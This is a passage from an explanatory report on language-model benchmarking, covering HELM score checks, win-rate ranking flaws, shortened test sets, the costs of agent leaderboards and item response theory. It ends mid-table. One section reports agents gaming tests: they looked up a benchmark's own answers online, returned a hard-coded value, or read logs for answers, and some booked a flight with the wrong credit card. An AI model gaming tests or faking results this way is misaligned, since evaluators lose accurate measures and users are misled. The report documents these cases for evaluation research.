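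Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained the HELM software since 1 June 2026, and CRFM adds no new evaluations to the leaderboards. The leaderboards remain online as a record of older models. People can still run the software, but parts of it may stop working as companies withdraw models or change their online services.

### Checking developers' MMLU scores

In 2024 CRFM used HELM to check the MMLU scores that developers had published for 25 models. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, by Mai and Liang, describes the tests, which covered all 57 subjects and gave every model the same five solved examples per subject. Each model had to write the letter of its answer.

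| Model | Developer's score | HELM's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.8 | 84.6 | −2.2 |
| GPT-4 (0613) | 86.4 | 82.4 | −4.0 |
| PaLM 2 Unicorn | 81.2 | 78.6 | −2.6 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 79.5 | 79.3 | −0.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 79.0 | 75.9 | −3.1 |
| Claude 2.1 | 78.5 | 73.5 | −5.0 |
| Qwen1.5 (72B) | 77.5 | 77.4 | −0.1 |
| Yi (34B) | 76.3 | 76.2 | −0.1 |
| Gemma (7B) | 64.3 | 66.1 | +1.8 |
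| Mistral v0.1 (7B) | 60.1 | 56.6 | −3.5 |

For 11 of the 25 models, the HELM score was within a point of the developer's. All eight closed models scored lower on HELM, by 1.4 to 5.0 points. Of the 17 open models, 16 were within 2 points of the developer's score, and most of those scored slightly higher on HELM. Mistral 7B differed by more, and Mai and Liang give no specific reason.

The gaps changed the ranking. Claude 2.1 would rank sixth of the 25 models on developers' scores but eleventh on HELM's, behind several open models with lower published scores.

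One explanation is that developers chose testing methods that made their models look better. Google reported 90.04% for Gemini Ultra using an elaborate procedure that let the model reason before answering, and compared this with GPT-4's score from ordinary five-example prompts. With ordinary prompts, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below the 86.4% OpenAI had published for GPT-4. Some developers also tested internal versions of their models that outsiders could not use.

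But HELM's prompts may have lowered the closed models' scores. Anthropic's service rejected the standard prompt for Claude 2, so the team had to rewrite it as a conversation. Claude 3 answered in full sentences until the team added an instruction to give only a letter. Independent testers can also disagree. For Gemini 1.0 Pro, Google reported 71.8%, HELM found 70.0%, and another research group got 65.22%. The check is good evidence that published scores for open models were mostly repeatable, but it cannot establish how much of the shortfall for closed models came from generous testing by their developers and how much from poorly suited prompts.

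### Mean win rate

The original HELM and HELM Lite rank models by mean win rate, the average share of rival models that a model beats:

mean win rate = average over scenarios of (rivals beaten / number of rivals)

Liang and colleagues chose win rate for HELM Lite because the scenarios use different kinds of score. Averaging the share of correct answers with a measure of translation quality has no clear meaning, but on any scale it is possible to count how often one model scores higher than another. They acknowledged the drawback that a model's win rate depends on which other models are in the table.

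That dependence can reverse the order of two models. Here are invented scores for four models on three scenarios.

| Scenario | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 75 | 50 | 45 |
| 2 | 70 | 65 | 40 | 45 |
| 3 | 50 | 58 | 55 | 52 |

If the table lists only A and B, A wins two of the three scenarios and leads by 0.67 to 0.33. Adding C and D leaves A at 0.67, since it beats all three rivals on scenarios 1 and 2 and none on scenario 3. B now beats two of its three rivals on scenarios 1 and 2 and all three on scenario 3, so its win rate rises to (0.67 + 0.67 + 1)/3 = 0.78. B takes first place even though A's and B's answers haven't changed and C and D have much lower average scores.

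*Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues, 2023) reports the same effect at the top of the real leaderboard. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and the largest model from the Canadian company Cohere swapped first and second place depending on whether the table included Cohere's medium-sized model. Companies often release one model in several sizes, which tend to have the same strengths. The largest beats the smaller ones on nearly every scenario, while another company's model beats them on only some. A company can therefore raise its best model's rank by releasing weaker versions of it, even if it doesn't intend to manipulate the ranking.

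Missing results can distort the ranking too. Perlitz and colleagues describe a model with win rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 on three scenarios, for an average of 0.6. If the third result is missing, HELM averages only the other two, which raises the model's average to 0.9 and puts it above a rival with win rates of 0.8 on all three.

HELM Long Context and HELM Arabic use plain mean scores instead, which don't depend on the other models in the table. But tests with widely spread scores affect a mean more, as on OpenCompass. In the Long Context results from Stanford CRFM, scores range from 0.35 to 0.70 for answering questions that draw on several documents, but only from 0.11 to 0.18 for summarising a novel. If the 11 models were ranked by mean win rate, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick would move from fifth place to second, though both positions are uncertain because each test has only 100 questions.

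### Measuring reliability

Perlitz and colleagues at IBM Research, who were mainly interested in cost, asked how much of HELM an organiser could cut before its rankings became unreliable. They recalculated the rankings from HELM's published results for 37 models, which covered the 16 core scenarios and about 65,000 questions.

They distinguish reliability from validity. A valid benchmark measures what its makers want to measure. A reliable one gives nearly the same answer when its makers replace one reasonable choice, such as a particular set of questions, with another. Their measure of reliability, Decision Impact on Reliability (DIoR), is

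DIoR = lower end of the 95% confidence interval for f(original result, result after a different choice)

where f measures how well the two results agree. To test the choice of 16 scenarios, for example, the researchers drew 16 at random from the same 16, allowing repeats. A typical draw leaves about six of them out and counts some others more than once. They ranked the models on the new set, measured the agreement with the original ranking, and repeated this 1,000 times. If 95% of the agreement values lay between 0.80 and 0.97, DIoR would be 0.80. Using the lower end makes the measure cautious, because a choice gets a high value only if nearly every alternative would have led to a similar result.

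The function f depends on what the reader wants to know. For the full ranking, Perlitz and colleagues used Kendall's tau. For the best model, they calculated how often the top two models changed places. They then removed the leader and repeated the test, up to five times, so that the result didn't depend on one pair. For the quality of each model, they used the change in its mean win rate.

### Cutting scenarios, questions and prompts

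Dropping scenarios was the worst way to save money, because reliability fell sharply with fewer of them. Perlitz and colleagues found that even with all 16, a different selection of scenarios would quite likely have changed the ranking, the scores and the winner.

This result assumes, as the paper openly states, that HELM's scenarios are a sample from a larger pool of equally good ones. But HELM's designers chose them deliberately to cover a range of uses. A company that cares only about those 16 tasks can ignore how the rankings would change with others. Most readers, however, take a high place on HELM as a sign of general ability, so the low reliability matters to them.

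HELM also made its ranking less stable by averaging the datasets within each scenario before comparing models. Its 16 scenarios contain 40 datasets, and counting each dataset separately cut the chance that two top models would change places from 22% to 14%. Datasets from the same scenario agreed no better in their rankings than datasets from different ones. This weakens the case for grouping, which would make sense if the datasets in a scenario tested one skill that would otherwise count too heavily.

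HELM had far more questions than its rankings needed. With a tenth of the questions in each scenario, the ranking was nearly the same. With one four-hundredth, or about ten questions per scenario, models still fell into the same small groups. The closer two models are in the ranking, the more questions are needed to tell which is better.

| Distance between the models | Testing needed to order them reliably |
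|---|---|
| Neighbours | They often change places even with every question |
| Two places apart | A quarter of HELM keeps the error rate under 5% on average |
| Four places or more | A hundredth of HELM, or less |

A few hundred questions per scenario separated the models into groups of about two. Using all the questions did no better, so the extra ones were of little use even for ranking closely matched models. The researchers wrote that in HELM's state at the time, "discussing the top model is pointless", though many people consult a leaderboard to find out which model is best.

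For prompts, they compared two ways of using the same number of queries. HELM put each question to a model with three different sets of solved examples, so 3,000 queries cover 1,000 questions. The alternative is to ask 3,000 different questions, each with a randomly chosen set of examples. This was more reliable, and it could match the reliability of HELM's method with less than half the queries. The result agrees with Miller's example, in which new questions reduced the error more than repeats of old ones.

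HELM Lite instead saved money by using the same set of examples for every question. If that set happens to suit one model better than another, the advantage affects the whole test. Varying the examples from question to question would have cost no more, and much of this luck would have averaged out.

### From coarse to fine

Perlitz and colleagues turned these results into a procedure called Flash-HELM, which finds a new model's place in an existing ranking. They reasoned that someone choosing a model may care whether it ranks second or fourth, but hardly whether it ranks 28th or 31st. The procedure therefore divides the ranking into five tiers and tests a model more thoroughly the higher it seems to rank.

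The evaluator starts with 20 questions per scenario and calculates the model's rank. The earlier analysis shows how many places off a rank based on so few questions may be. The evaluator subtracts this margin from the rank to get the best place the model could plausibly hold. If that place is in the bottom tier, testing stops. Otherwise, the evaluator repeats the calculation with 50 questions per scenario, then if necessary with 200, 1,000 and finally all of them, each time checking against the next tier up.

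Suppose the margin of error after 20 questions is four places. A model ranked 30th could be 26th at best, which is still in the bottom tier, so it needs no more testing. A model ranked 22nd could be 18th, which is above the bottom tier, so it goes on to 50 questions.

This table shows what each stage costs for 16 scenarios, compared with the full 65,000 questions.

| Questions per scenario | Tier it can settle | Questions in total | Saving |
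|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20th and below | 320 | about 200 times |
| 50 | 10th to 19th | 800 | about 80 times |
| 200 | 5th to 9th | 3,200 | about 20 times |
| 1,000 | 2nd to 4th | up to 16,000 | about 4 times |
| All | 1st | 65,000 | none |

The paper's headline figure, a reduction in testing of 100 times or more, therefore applies to weak models. If each of 40 models stopped at the stage for its own tier, the whole table would need about 144,000 answers instead of 2.6 million, or 18 times fewer. Nearly half of those answers would come from the one model that gets the full test. The cost could fall by a smaller factor, since the best models are often the most expensive to run.

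The researchers tried the procedure on seven models that HELM had added after the version they analysed. All seven ranked close to their full-HELM positions, within the margins set for their tiers. The test was small but fair, because these models were not used to set the margins. The full ranking is an imperfect standard, since neighbouring models could easily have come out in the other order.

Reduced testing preserves the broad tiers but not the order of models with similar scores. On HELM in 2023 that was a small loss, because the full test couldn't reliably order them either. The 37 models also differed widely in ability, so small samples were enough to tell most of them apart. For a model that gets about half its answers right, 320 questions give a standard error of 2.8 points. That is enough to separate a model at 40% from one at 60%, but it could reliably order few of the models on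 a leaderboard where dozens are within 3 points of each other. Perlitz and colleagues warn that each model's rank would shift more if many similar models were added. A leaderboard that tests only the leading companies' newest models would need the longer and more expensive stages of testing for most entries.

### Later tests

Stanford CRFM adopted the idea. Its guide, *Efficient Benchmarking*, explains how users can run a fraction of HELM's questions on their own model and compare the results with the published ones.

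In 2025 Stanford CRFM reported a way to reduce testing further by choosing questions with a statistical model instead of at random. The researchers fitted the statistical model to answers from 183 language models on more than 78,000 HELM questions. They then tested the method on a dataset of online comments with Llama 3.1 8B, which they had left out of the fitting. Over the first 200 questions, it estimated Llama's ability more accurately than random selection did. This supports the finding that HELM had more questions than it needed, although the test covered only one model and one dataset.

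The advice never to drop scenarios is more open to challenge. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) cites an analysis of 29 models on 27 HELM tasks in which three underlying abilities explained the pattern of scores. If so, many of a model's scores should be predictable from a few others, and an evaluator could skip some scenarios. This is compatible with the finding behind the advice. A prediction that is off by a few points will usually still put a model in the right part of a table, but mean win rate depends on which model is ahead on each scenario, and an error of that size can turn a narrow win into a loss.

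All of this work concerns tests made up of many short, separate questions. Hugging Face notes that agent benchmarks are noisier, depend on the scaffold and can only be partly shortened.

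## The Holistic Agent Leaderboard and the cost of testing agents

The average HELM query used about 700 tokens. An agent uses far more, because it takes many steps on one task and its model reads the record of all earlier steps before each new one. Suppose each step adds 500 tokens to the record. After 20 steps the record is 10,000 tokens long, but the model has read 105,000 in total. After 40 steps it has read 410,000, so doubling the steps almost quadruples the reading. Many companies charge less for text their model has just processed, a discount known as caching, so the cost rises less steeply.

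Agent scores are also harder to interpret. They depend on both the model and its scaffold, as the AgentCompass results for Gemini and DeepSeek showed, and an agent may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next.

A team led from Princeton University built a leaderboard to address these problems. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 attempts at tasks, using nine models on nine benchmarks, for about $40,000. On average, each attempt cost $1.84 and used 115,000 tokens. In 2022, Stanford's HELM team spent a similar sum on fees and got millions of answers.

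### Models, benchmarks and machines

The nine models ranged from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to cheap ones such as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $75 per million output tokens, while Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.40. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) used the leaderboard's records to calculate the cost of seven of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Tasks | Median cost, whole benchmark | Median cost per task |
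|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixes reported bugs in software | 50 | $163 | $3.26 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduces the results of research papers | 45 | $66 | $1.47 |
| SciCode | Programs scientific algorithms | 65 | $67 | $1.03 |
| Online Mind2Web | Completes tasks on live websites | 300 | $276 | $0.92 |
| GAIA | Answers questions that need web research | 165 | $140 | $0.85 |
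| TAU-bench Airline | Handles requests from airline customers | 50 | $22 | $0.44 |
| USACO | Solves competitive programming problems | 307 | $56 | $0.18 |

Costs varied widely around the medians. One SWE-bench task cost $0.08 with DeepSeek R1 and $32 with Claude Opus 4.1 at its high reasoning setting. Kapoor and colleagues did not run Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected the run to cost about $20,000, nearly twice the highest fee for testing one model on all of HELM.

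The leaderboard's harness requires a scaffold to provide only a single function that takes a task and returns a response. The harness logs every call to the model and adds up the tokens and their price. It also runs the tasks in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines (isolated computers rented from Microsoft's cloud service), which cuts the wait from weeks to hours. As on OpenCompass, running tasks in parallel doesn't reduce the number of tokens. It also makes the agents' speeds hard to measure, since the simultaneous requests can exceed the model providers' limits.

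For three benchmarks, the team compared a specialised scaffold with its own general-purpose one. The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of 24 comparisons.

### Accuracy beside cost

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, on Princeton University's *HAL* website, lists the cost of running each agent next to its accuracy.

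| Benchmark | Model and scaffold | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (high), SWE-Agent | 72.0% | $464 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Claude Opus 4.1, SWE-Agent | 68.0% | $1,351 |
| Online Mind2Web | GPT-5 (medium), SeeAct | 42.3% | $171 |
| Online Mind2Web | Claude Sonnet 4, Browser-Use | 40.0% | $1,577 |
| SciCode | o3 (medium), tool calling | 9.2% | $111 |
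| SciCode | o4-mini (low), zero shot | 9.2% | $1.74 |

On SciCode, o4-mini solved as many problems as o3 for a sixty-fourth of the price. A table of accuracy alone would show a tie.

For each benchmark the team also draws a Pareto frontier, a line through the agents that offer the best accuracy for their cost. The line assumes that tasks can be split between agents. If one agent solves 40% of tasks for $100 and another solves 60% for $200, sending half the tasks to each should solve 50% for $150. An agent that solves 48% for $150 therefore falls below the line.

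On average, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it for seven of the nine benchmarks, and Claude Opus 4.1 for only one. That makes Gemini good value, but a cheap agent can be on the frontier and still be too inaccurate for most uses.

Dollar comparisons also go out of date quickly. OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% after its release, and the team's figures use prices from September 2025. When the team counted tokens instead of dollars, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three benchmarks.

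### Did more reasoning help?

Kapoor and colleagues ran four models at a lower and a higher reasoning setting, in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. The higher setting improved accuracy in 15 combinations and gave equal or lower accuracy in the other 21. These results are weaker than the claim in their summary that higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy in most runs.

If reasoning effort made no difference, about half the comparisons would favour the lower setting by chance and a few would be ties, which is close to the result of 21 out of 36. This is evidence against a large, consistent benefit from more reasoning in these tests, but little evidence that it does harm. The higher setting was also modest for Anthropic's models, which could use 4,096 tokens for reasoning.

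In two later entries on the website, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved two more of the 50 SWE-bench tasks with high reasoning than without it, but about six fewer of the 165 GAIA tasks. Chance could easily explain both differences. The SWE-bench run with high reasoning also cost less, at $464 instead of $506.

### What the scores hid

The team searched 1,634 records of agents' work on three benchmarks with Docent, software that uses a language model to find described behaviour in long logs. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a test of web research, an agent had found the benchmark's own answers online. In one of these cases, which Kirgis (2025) describes in *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet opened the benchmark's page after the dataset appeared in its search results. On another task, DeepSeek V3 was asked to reproduce a paper's results, failed to produce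 the necessary document, and answered with a value it had hard-coded.

An agent that declines to answer also gets the same score of zero as one that books a flight with the wrong credit card, as some agents did. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent ran into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file. The test setup may therefore have caused some of those failures, although the agent might have failed anyway. Agents on AssistantBench are also instructed not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld a correct answer because it wasn't certain.

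The most expensive problem the team found was in TAU-bench, whose official scaffold gave the model solved examples from the benchmark itself. The team noticed this only after paying for the runs, and discarded the results.

Kapoor and colleagues checked a sample of Docent's findings by hand. That shows how often Docent raises a false alarm, but not how many shortcuts it misses.

### From new models to reliability

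The website now reports 26,597 attempts, but the team has paused adding new models. Its top entries date from 2025, so it no longer shows which agents are strongest.

Claude Opus 4.1 had scored 51.1% on CORE-Bench Hard with the specialised scaffold, for $412. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored 77.8% for $87 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When the team marked the answers by hand, the score rose to 95.5%, and the team declared the benchmark solved. Correcting the marking errors added about eight of the 45 tasks to the score, more than the gap between most neighbouring entries.

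The team has turned to reliability, and Princeton University now runs a dashboard that rates agents on qualities such as consistency and robustness as well as accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues describe the approach in a 2026 paper.

### How much a score varies between runs

Most entries on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard rest on one attempt per task, as Ndzomga points out, so its data give little idea of how much an agent's score would change on a second run. For example, suppose a benchmark has 50 tasks, and an agent always solves 20 of them, never solves 10, and solves each of the other 20 half the time. Its average score is 60%, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points from run to run, so two runs would typically differ by around 5 points.

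Averaging four runs halves that variation to 2.2 points but, as in Miller's example, does much less for the total error.

| Runs per task | Error from run-to-run variation | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 points | 6.9 points |
| 4 | 2.2 points | 5.7 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 5.3 points |

A developer should repeat the runs to find out whether a change helped on these 50 tasks, but would need more tasks to find out which agent is better at such work in general.

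Test results also vary for reasons outside the agent. Live websites and closed models change, and Kapoor and colleagues found that services reselling access to open models may deliver compressed versions.

### The price of one entry

Running Claude Opus 4.1 on 50 SWE-bench tasks cost $1,351, or $27 per task. Running each task five times, as the Terminal-Bench leaderboard does with its command-line tasks, would cost $6,757.

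Running Claude Opus 4.1 on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 multiple-choice science questions, would cost about $74 at an illustrative 5,000 tokens per answer. One run of the agent benchmark costs 18 times as much and gives a less precise score. With 68% of 50 tasks solved, its standard error is 6.6 points, compared with 2.8 for a model that scores 80% on GPQA Diamond. Matching that precision would take about 270 coding tasks and cost about $7,300, about a hundred times the price of the multiple-choice test.

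Cutting tasks saves less on agent benchmarks because they have few to cut. Going from MMLU's 14,042 questions to 100 removes 99% of the work and still leaves 100 answers, but a fifth of a 50-task benchmark is ten tasks. In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, van Deursen and colleagues (2026) used the recorded results of 12 to 101 agents on each of ten benchmarks to compare each agent's score on a random fifth of the tasks with its score on the full benchmark. The median error was 3.3 points on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, and between 9 and 11 points on the three benchmarks with 45 to 50 tasks. These errors add to the uncertainty in the full score. Running a fifth of the tasks five times each to steady the results takes as many runs as completing the full benchmark once.

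### Falling prices and larger tests

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) looked for the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five benchmarks and found that the price falls by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond cost $0.30 a question with an OpenAI reasoning model. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for $0.0004 a question, which would make the whole test cost 8 cents. The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, and after two years the decline slows to 32% a quarter.

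The five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games such as chess, according to the Epoch AI researchers. It is less clear how far the trend applies to long agent tasks. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found no firm evidence that the price of a completed task had fallen after accounting for quality. But Zhu's data for that question covered only 14 of the 87 models behind the Epoch estimate, and Zhu says the data cannot be used to test that estimate. Earlier estimates varied widely between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a finding that the cost of a correct answer fell 24-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of competition problems, but only threefold on the harder AIME 2024.

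Leaderboard organisers don't get the full benefit of the 13-fold fall, because they pay to run the newest models on tests that still challenge them. GPT-6 Astra already scores 96.3% on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page, so the 8-cent test leaves little room to measure improvement among the top models. If tasks grow from 10 steps to 40 and the organiser runs each three times instead of once, the model reads 45 times as many tokens, by the same arithmetic as before. The bill would then more than triple even if tokens became 13 times cheaper.

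Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the firm's current index of nine evaluations. The firm runs most of those with 132 tasks or fewer three or five times. Counting these repeats, each model makes 6,252 attempts. About 1,550 are long agent tasks, which make up 60% of the index's weight, and 4,000 are short answers, which make up 25%. The firm also reports what each model costs to run, using providers' token counts and its own measurements of how much caching saves.

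*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports dollar costs for several benchmarks, taken from the OpenHands Index, a leaderboard that runs every model through the OpenHands scaffold. The costs are for one pass in June 2026.

| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude 5 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | $64 | $300 | $674 | 54 |
| GAIA | $297 | $122 | $1,305 | 165 |
| SWT-bench | $810 | $460 | $735 | 500 |
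| SWE-bench Verified | $935 | $760 | $715 | 500 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | $641 | $1,453 | $2,270 | 517 |
| Total | $2,747 | $3,095 | $5,699 | 1,736 |

Agents account for nearly all the cost of running an index like the Artificial Analysis one. Its 1,550 agent attempts would cost around $2,800 at GPT-5.5's average of $1.78 per task. Its 4,000 short answers would cost about $100 at 5,000 tokens each and $5 per million tokens.

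The OpenHands figures are some evidence that prices have fallen. SWE-bench Verified cost $1.43 to $1.87 per task, about half the median on the Princeton leaderboard, which used a 50-task version of the benchmark a year earlier. But the scaffolds differ, and the treatment of caching discounts may differ too.

### Cheaper ways to test agents

Ndzomga's method keeps only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. The information a task gives about an agent's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the task's success rate. This product is 0.25 when p is 50% and only 0.05 when p is 5%.

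This removed between 44% and 70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks. On the six with cost data, it saved about $447 of the roughly $720 spent per agent. The shortened tests ranked agents much as the full ones did, with a Spearman's rho between 0.90 and 0.99, even for scaffolds that were not used to choose the tasks. On CORE-Bench Hard, random selections of the same size had an average rho of 0.78 and could fall below 0.6. But an organiser must first run at least five to ten agents on every task, and SciCode had only four tasks of middling difficulty.

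The agreement is also somewhat inflated because Ndzomga took the short and full scores from the same attempts, so a lucky success counts in both. The short score would probably agree less well with a new run of the full benchmark.

Tasks of middling difficulty predict an agent's actual score poorly. When Asgari and colleagues adapted the method to select a fifth of the tasks, its median error on CORE-Bench Hard was 31 points, compared with 9 for a random fifth. The typical agent fails 77% of that benchmark's tasks, so the middling ones are much easier than the rest. Ndzomga found the same weakness and recommends publishing only ranks from a shortened test, or correcting the scores with a statistical model.

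Asgari and colleagues had more success estimating scores with a technique from software testing. It needs no earlier results and sorts tasks into categories by features such as type, software project and length, then takes one task from each category in turn. For GPT-5.2 Codex on SWE-bench Verified, it cut the cost from $225 to $47 and gave an estimate within 0.8 points of the score on the full benchmark. Its median error on SWE-bench Verified was 1.8 points, compared with 3.3 for random selection. On USACO, however, its median error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random selection.

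The technique beat random selection overall in a statistical test that treated each agent on each benchmark as a separate case, for 298 cases in all. But every agent on a benchmark got the same selection of tasks, so the study is closer to ten trials than to 298. Random selection still has the advantage that its likely error is known beforehand.

*cua-speedrun* (2026) describes a related method for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The method looks for a small set of tasks on which the spread of agents' scores matches the spread on the full benchmark, then tests that set on an agent left out of the selection.

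Shi and colleagues instead stop the agent before it finishes a task. In one of their examples, an agent made the correct one-line fix at step 23 and spent the remaining 22 steps testing it. Their program, EarlyEval, checks for signs of success or failure, such as repeated actions, error messages or edits that resemble the known solution. After each step, two small statistical models, trained on earlier agents' runs, estimate the chances of success and of failure. When either estimate passes a threshold, EarlyEval stops the agent and records the predicted result.

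They tested it on more than 21,000 recorded runs, each time leaving out the agent under test. On SWE-bench Verified, it stopped about 35% of runs early and predicted 95% of their outcomes correctly, which implies that about nine of 500 tasks would be marked wrongly. Some of these errors cancel out, so an agent's score moved by only 1.1 points on average. The method saved 26% of the steps and a larger share of the input tokens, 33%, because the last steps have the longest record to read. On two other benchmarks, it saved between 13% and 25% of the steps, and scores shifted by up to about 2 points.

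Early stopping could be combined with a smaller set of tasks. Running a fifth of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and cutting a quarter of their steps would leave about 15% of the original work. But predictions based on past agents may be wrong for an agent that works in a new way. Stopping a run early also shortens its log, and the Princeton team found agents looking up answers by reading logs.

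## tinyBenchmarks: estimating a score from about 100 questions

Researchers who want to shorten a benchmark of short questions can look up how thousands of earlier models answered each question. Hugging Face published each model's answer to every question on its Open LLM Leaderboard, so anyone could build a response matrix without running any models. For *metabench*, Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024) gathered more than 152 million marks this way, covering 6,875 models from 1,355 users. They put the data online as a 620-megabyte file (*metabench*, 2024).

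A response matrix helps because models' results on different questions are related. If nearly every earlier model that solved one hard chemistry question also solved twenty easier ones, there is little point in asking a new model all 21.

*tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) used such data to estimate a model's score on a whole benchmark from about 100 questions. The source models are those whose full results are already known, and the target model is the new one. The method first chooses a subset of questions for the target model to answer, then predicts its full score from those answers.

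The simplest method is to choose questions at random and use the target's average on them as the estimate. For MMLU, the researchers drew almost equal numbers from each of the 57 subjects, as Perlitz and colleagues had done when they cut down HELM. With 100 random questions and a true score of 60%, the standard error is 4.9 points. The estimate therefore misses by about 4 points on average, which is the error a more elaborate method has to beat.

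### Anchor points

One alternative is to group questions that models answer alike and ask only one question from each group. Vivek and colleagues proposed this in 2023 for classification tasks and called the chosen questions anchor points. Maia Polo and colleagues adapted the idea to leaderboard data.

Here is an invented benchmark of ten questions that four source models have answered.

| Questions | Ash | Birch | Cedar | Elm | Share of the benchmark |
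|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | right | right | right | wrong | 50% |
| 6 to 8 | right | right | wrong | wrong | 30% |
| 9 and 10 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | 20% |

The target model answers questions 1, 6 and 9, one from each group. If it gets only question 1 right, its estimated score is 50%, because that question represents half of the benchmark's questions. A plain average of the three answers would give 33%.

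With hundreds of source models, few questions have the same pattern of right and wrong answers, so tinyBenchmarks uses a clustering algorithm called K-means to group questions with similar patterns. K-means treats each question's pattern as a point in space, places a chosen number of centres among the points, and moves them until each is in the middle of its own group. The question nearest each centre becomes that group's anchor point, and its weight is the group's share of the benchmark.

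The method assumes that the target model will follow the same patterns of right and wrong answers as the source models. Two questions about unrelated subjects may have similar patterns by coincidence, or because the source models learned both subjects equally well. A model trained mainly on medicine might answer one correctly and get the other wrong.

### Item response theory

Maia Polo and colleagues also described each question in a way that depends less on coincidences. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that designers of exams such as the SAT use to compare candidates and questions. It gives the probability of a correct answer as

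P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a·θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the language model's ability. The number b is the question's difficulty, and a higher b lowers the chance of success. The number a determines how strongly that chance depends on ability. If a is large, models just above a certain ability are much more likely to answer correctly than models just below it. If a is near zero, strong and weak models do about equally well.

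The formula also works with several abilities at once. θ and a are then lists of numbers, and a·θ means multiplying them pair by pair and adding the results. Suppose a model has an ability of 1 in the first dimension and −0.5 in the second. A question with a = (1.5, 0.2) and b = 0 depends mostly on the first dimension, and the model has an 80% chance of solving it. If a is (0.2, 1.5) and b is still 0, the chance falls to 37%. The fitting program does not label the dimensions. One might resemble mathematical skill, but they may not have clear meanings.

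To estimate a target model's ability, the program looks for the θ that makes the model's actual answers most probable. For example, a model might answer two questions with a = 1, getting the easy one (b = 0) right and the hard one (b = 2) wrong.

| Ability θ | Chance of solving the easy question | Chance of solving the hard question | Chance of this exact result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
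| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.26 |

The last column is the chance of solving the easy question multiplied by the chance of failing the hard one. It is highest at θ = 1, so the estimated ability is 1. With only two answers, this estimate is very uncertain, and abilities of 0 and 2 fit almost as well. If the model had solved both questions, there would be no finite estimate, because a higher ability would always fit better. Such cases are rare with a hundred questions of varied difficulty.

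The researchers estimated a and b from the source models' answers, together with those models' abilities. They tried versions with 2, 5, 10 and 15 abilities to see which best predicted answers left out of the fitting. Each question is then described by at most 16 numbers instead of one mark for each of several hundred models. Clustering the questions on those numbers gives another set of anchor points, based on how hard the questions are and which abilities they require.

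### Filling in the unasked questions

Once the program has estimated the target's ability, it can also calculate the target's chance of solving each question it was not asked. Suppose the benchmark in the last example has three more questions, with a = 1 and difficulties of −1, 0 and 1. At θ = 1, the target's chances of solving them are 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50. Adding the one question it answered correctly gives an expected 3.11 correct answers out of five, or 62%. This is higher than the 50% it scored on the questions it was asked because the other three are easier on average.

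This fill-in estimate can draw on several benchmarks at once. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a model that answers 100 questions from each of six benchmarks gives 600 answers from which to estimate its abilities. But if the IRT formula describes a benchmark badly, asking more questions won't remove the error. The weighted average over the anchor points has the opposite weakness: it depends on few answers, so it is noisy, but it improves as the subset grows. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore blended the two:

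estimate = λ × (weighted subset score) + (1 − λ) × (fill-in estimate)

The weight λ is e²/(e² + v/n), where e is the typical error of the IRT predictions, v is the variance of the marks, and n is the number of questions in the subset. The researchers measured e on source models held back from the fitting. For anchor points, they divided v by 4 because they assumed that anchor points are less noisy than random questions.

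For example, if e is 2 points (0.02) and v is 0.2, then λ with 100 anchor points is 0.0004/(0.0004 + 0.0005) = 0.44. If the weighted subset score is 64% and the fill-in estimate is 60%, the blend is 61.8%. With 400 anchor points, λ rises to 0.76 because a score based on more of the target's own answers is more reliable.

### Results with 100 questions

Maia Polo and colleagues tested these methods on four sets of published results. The main set covered 395 models from the first Open LLM Leaderboard. They used three quarters of the models as source models and estimated the scores of the rest. The subsets below have 100 questions per benchmark, or per scenario for HELM.

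| Published results | Models | Questions in full | Questions in the subset | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
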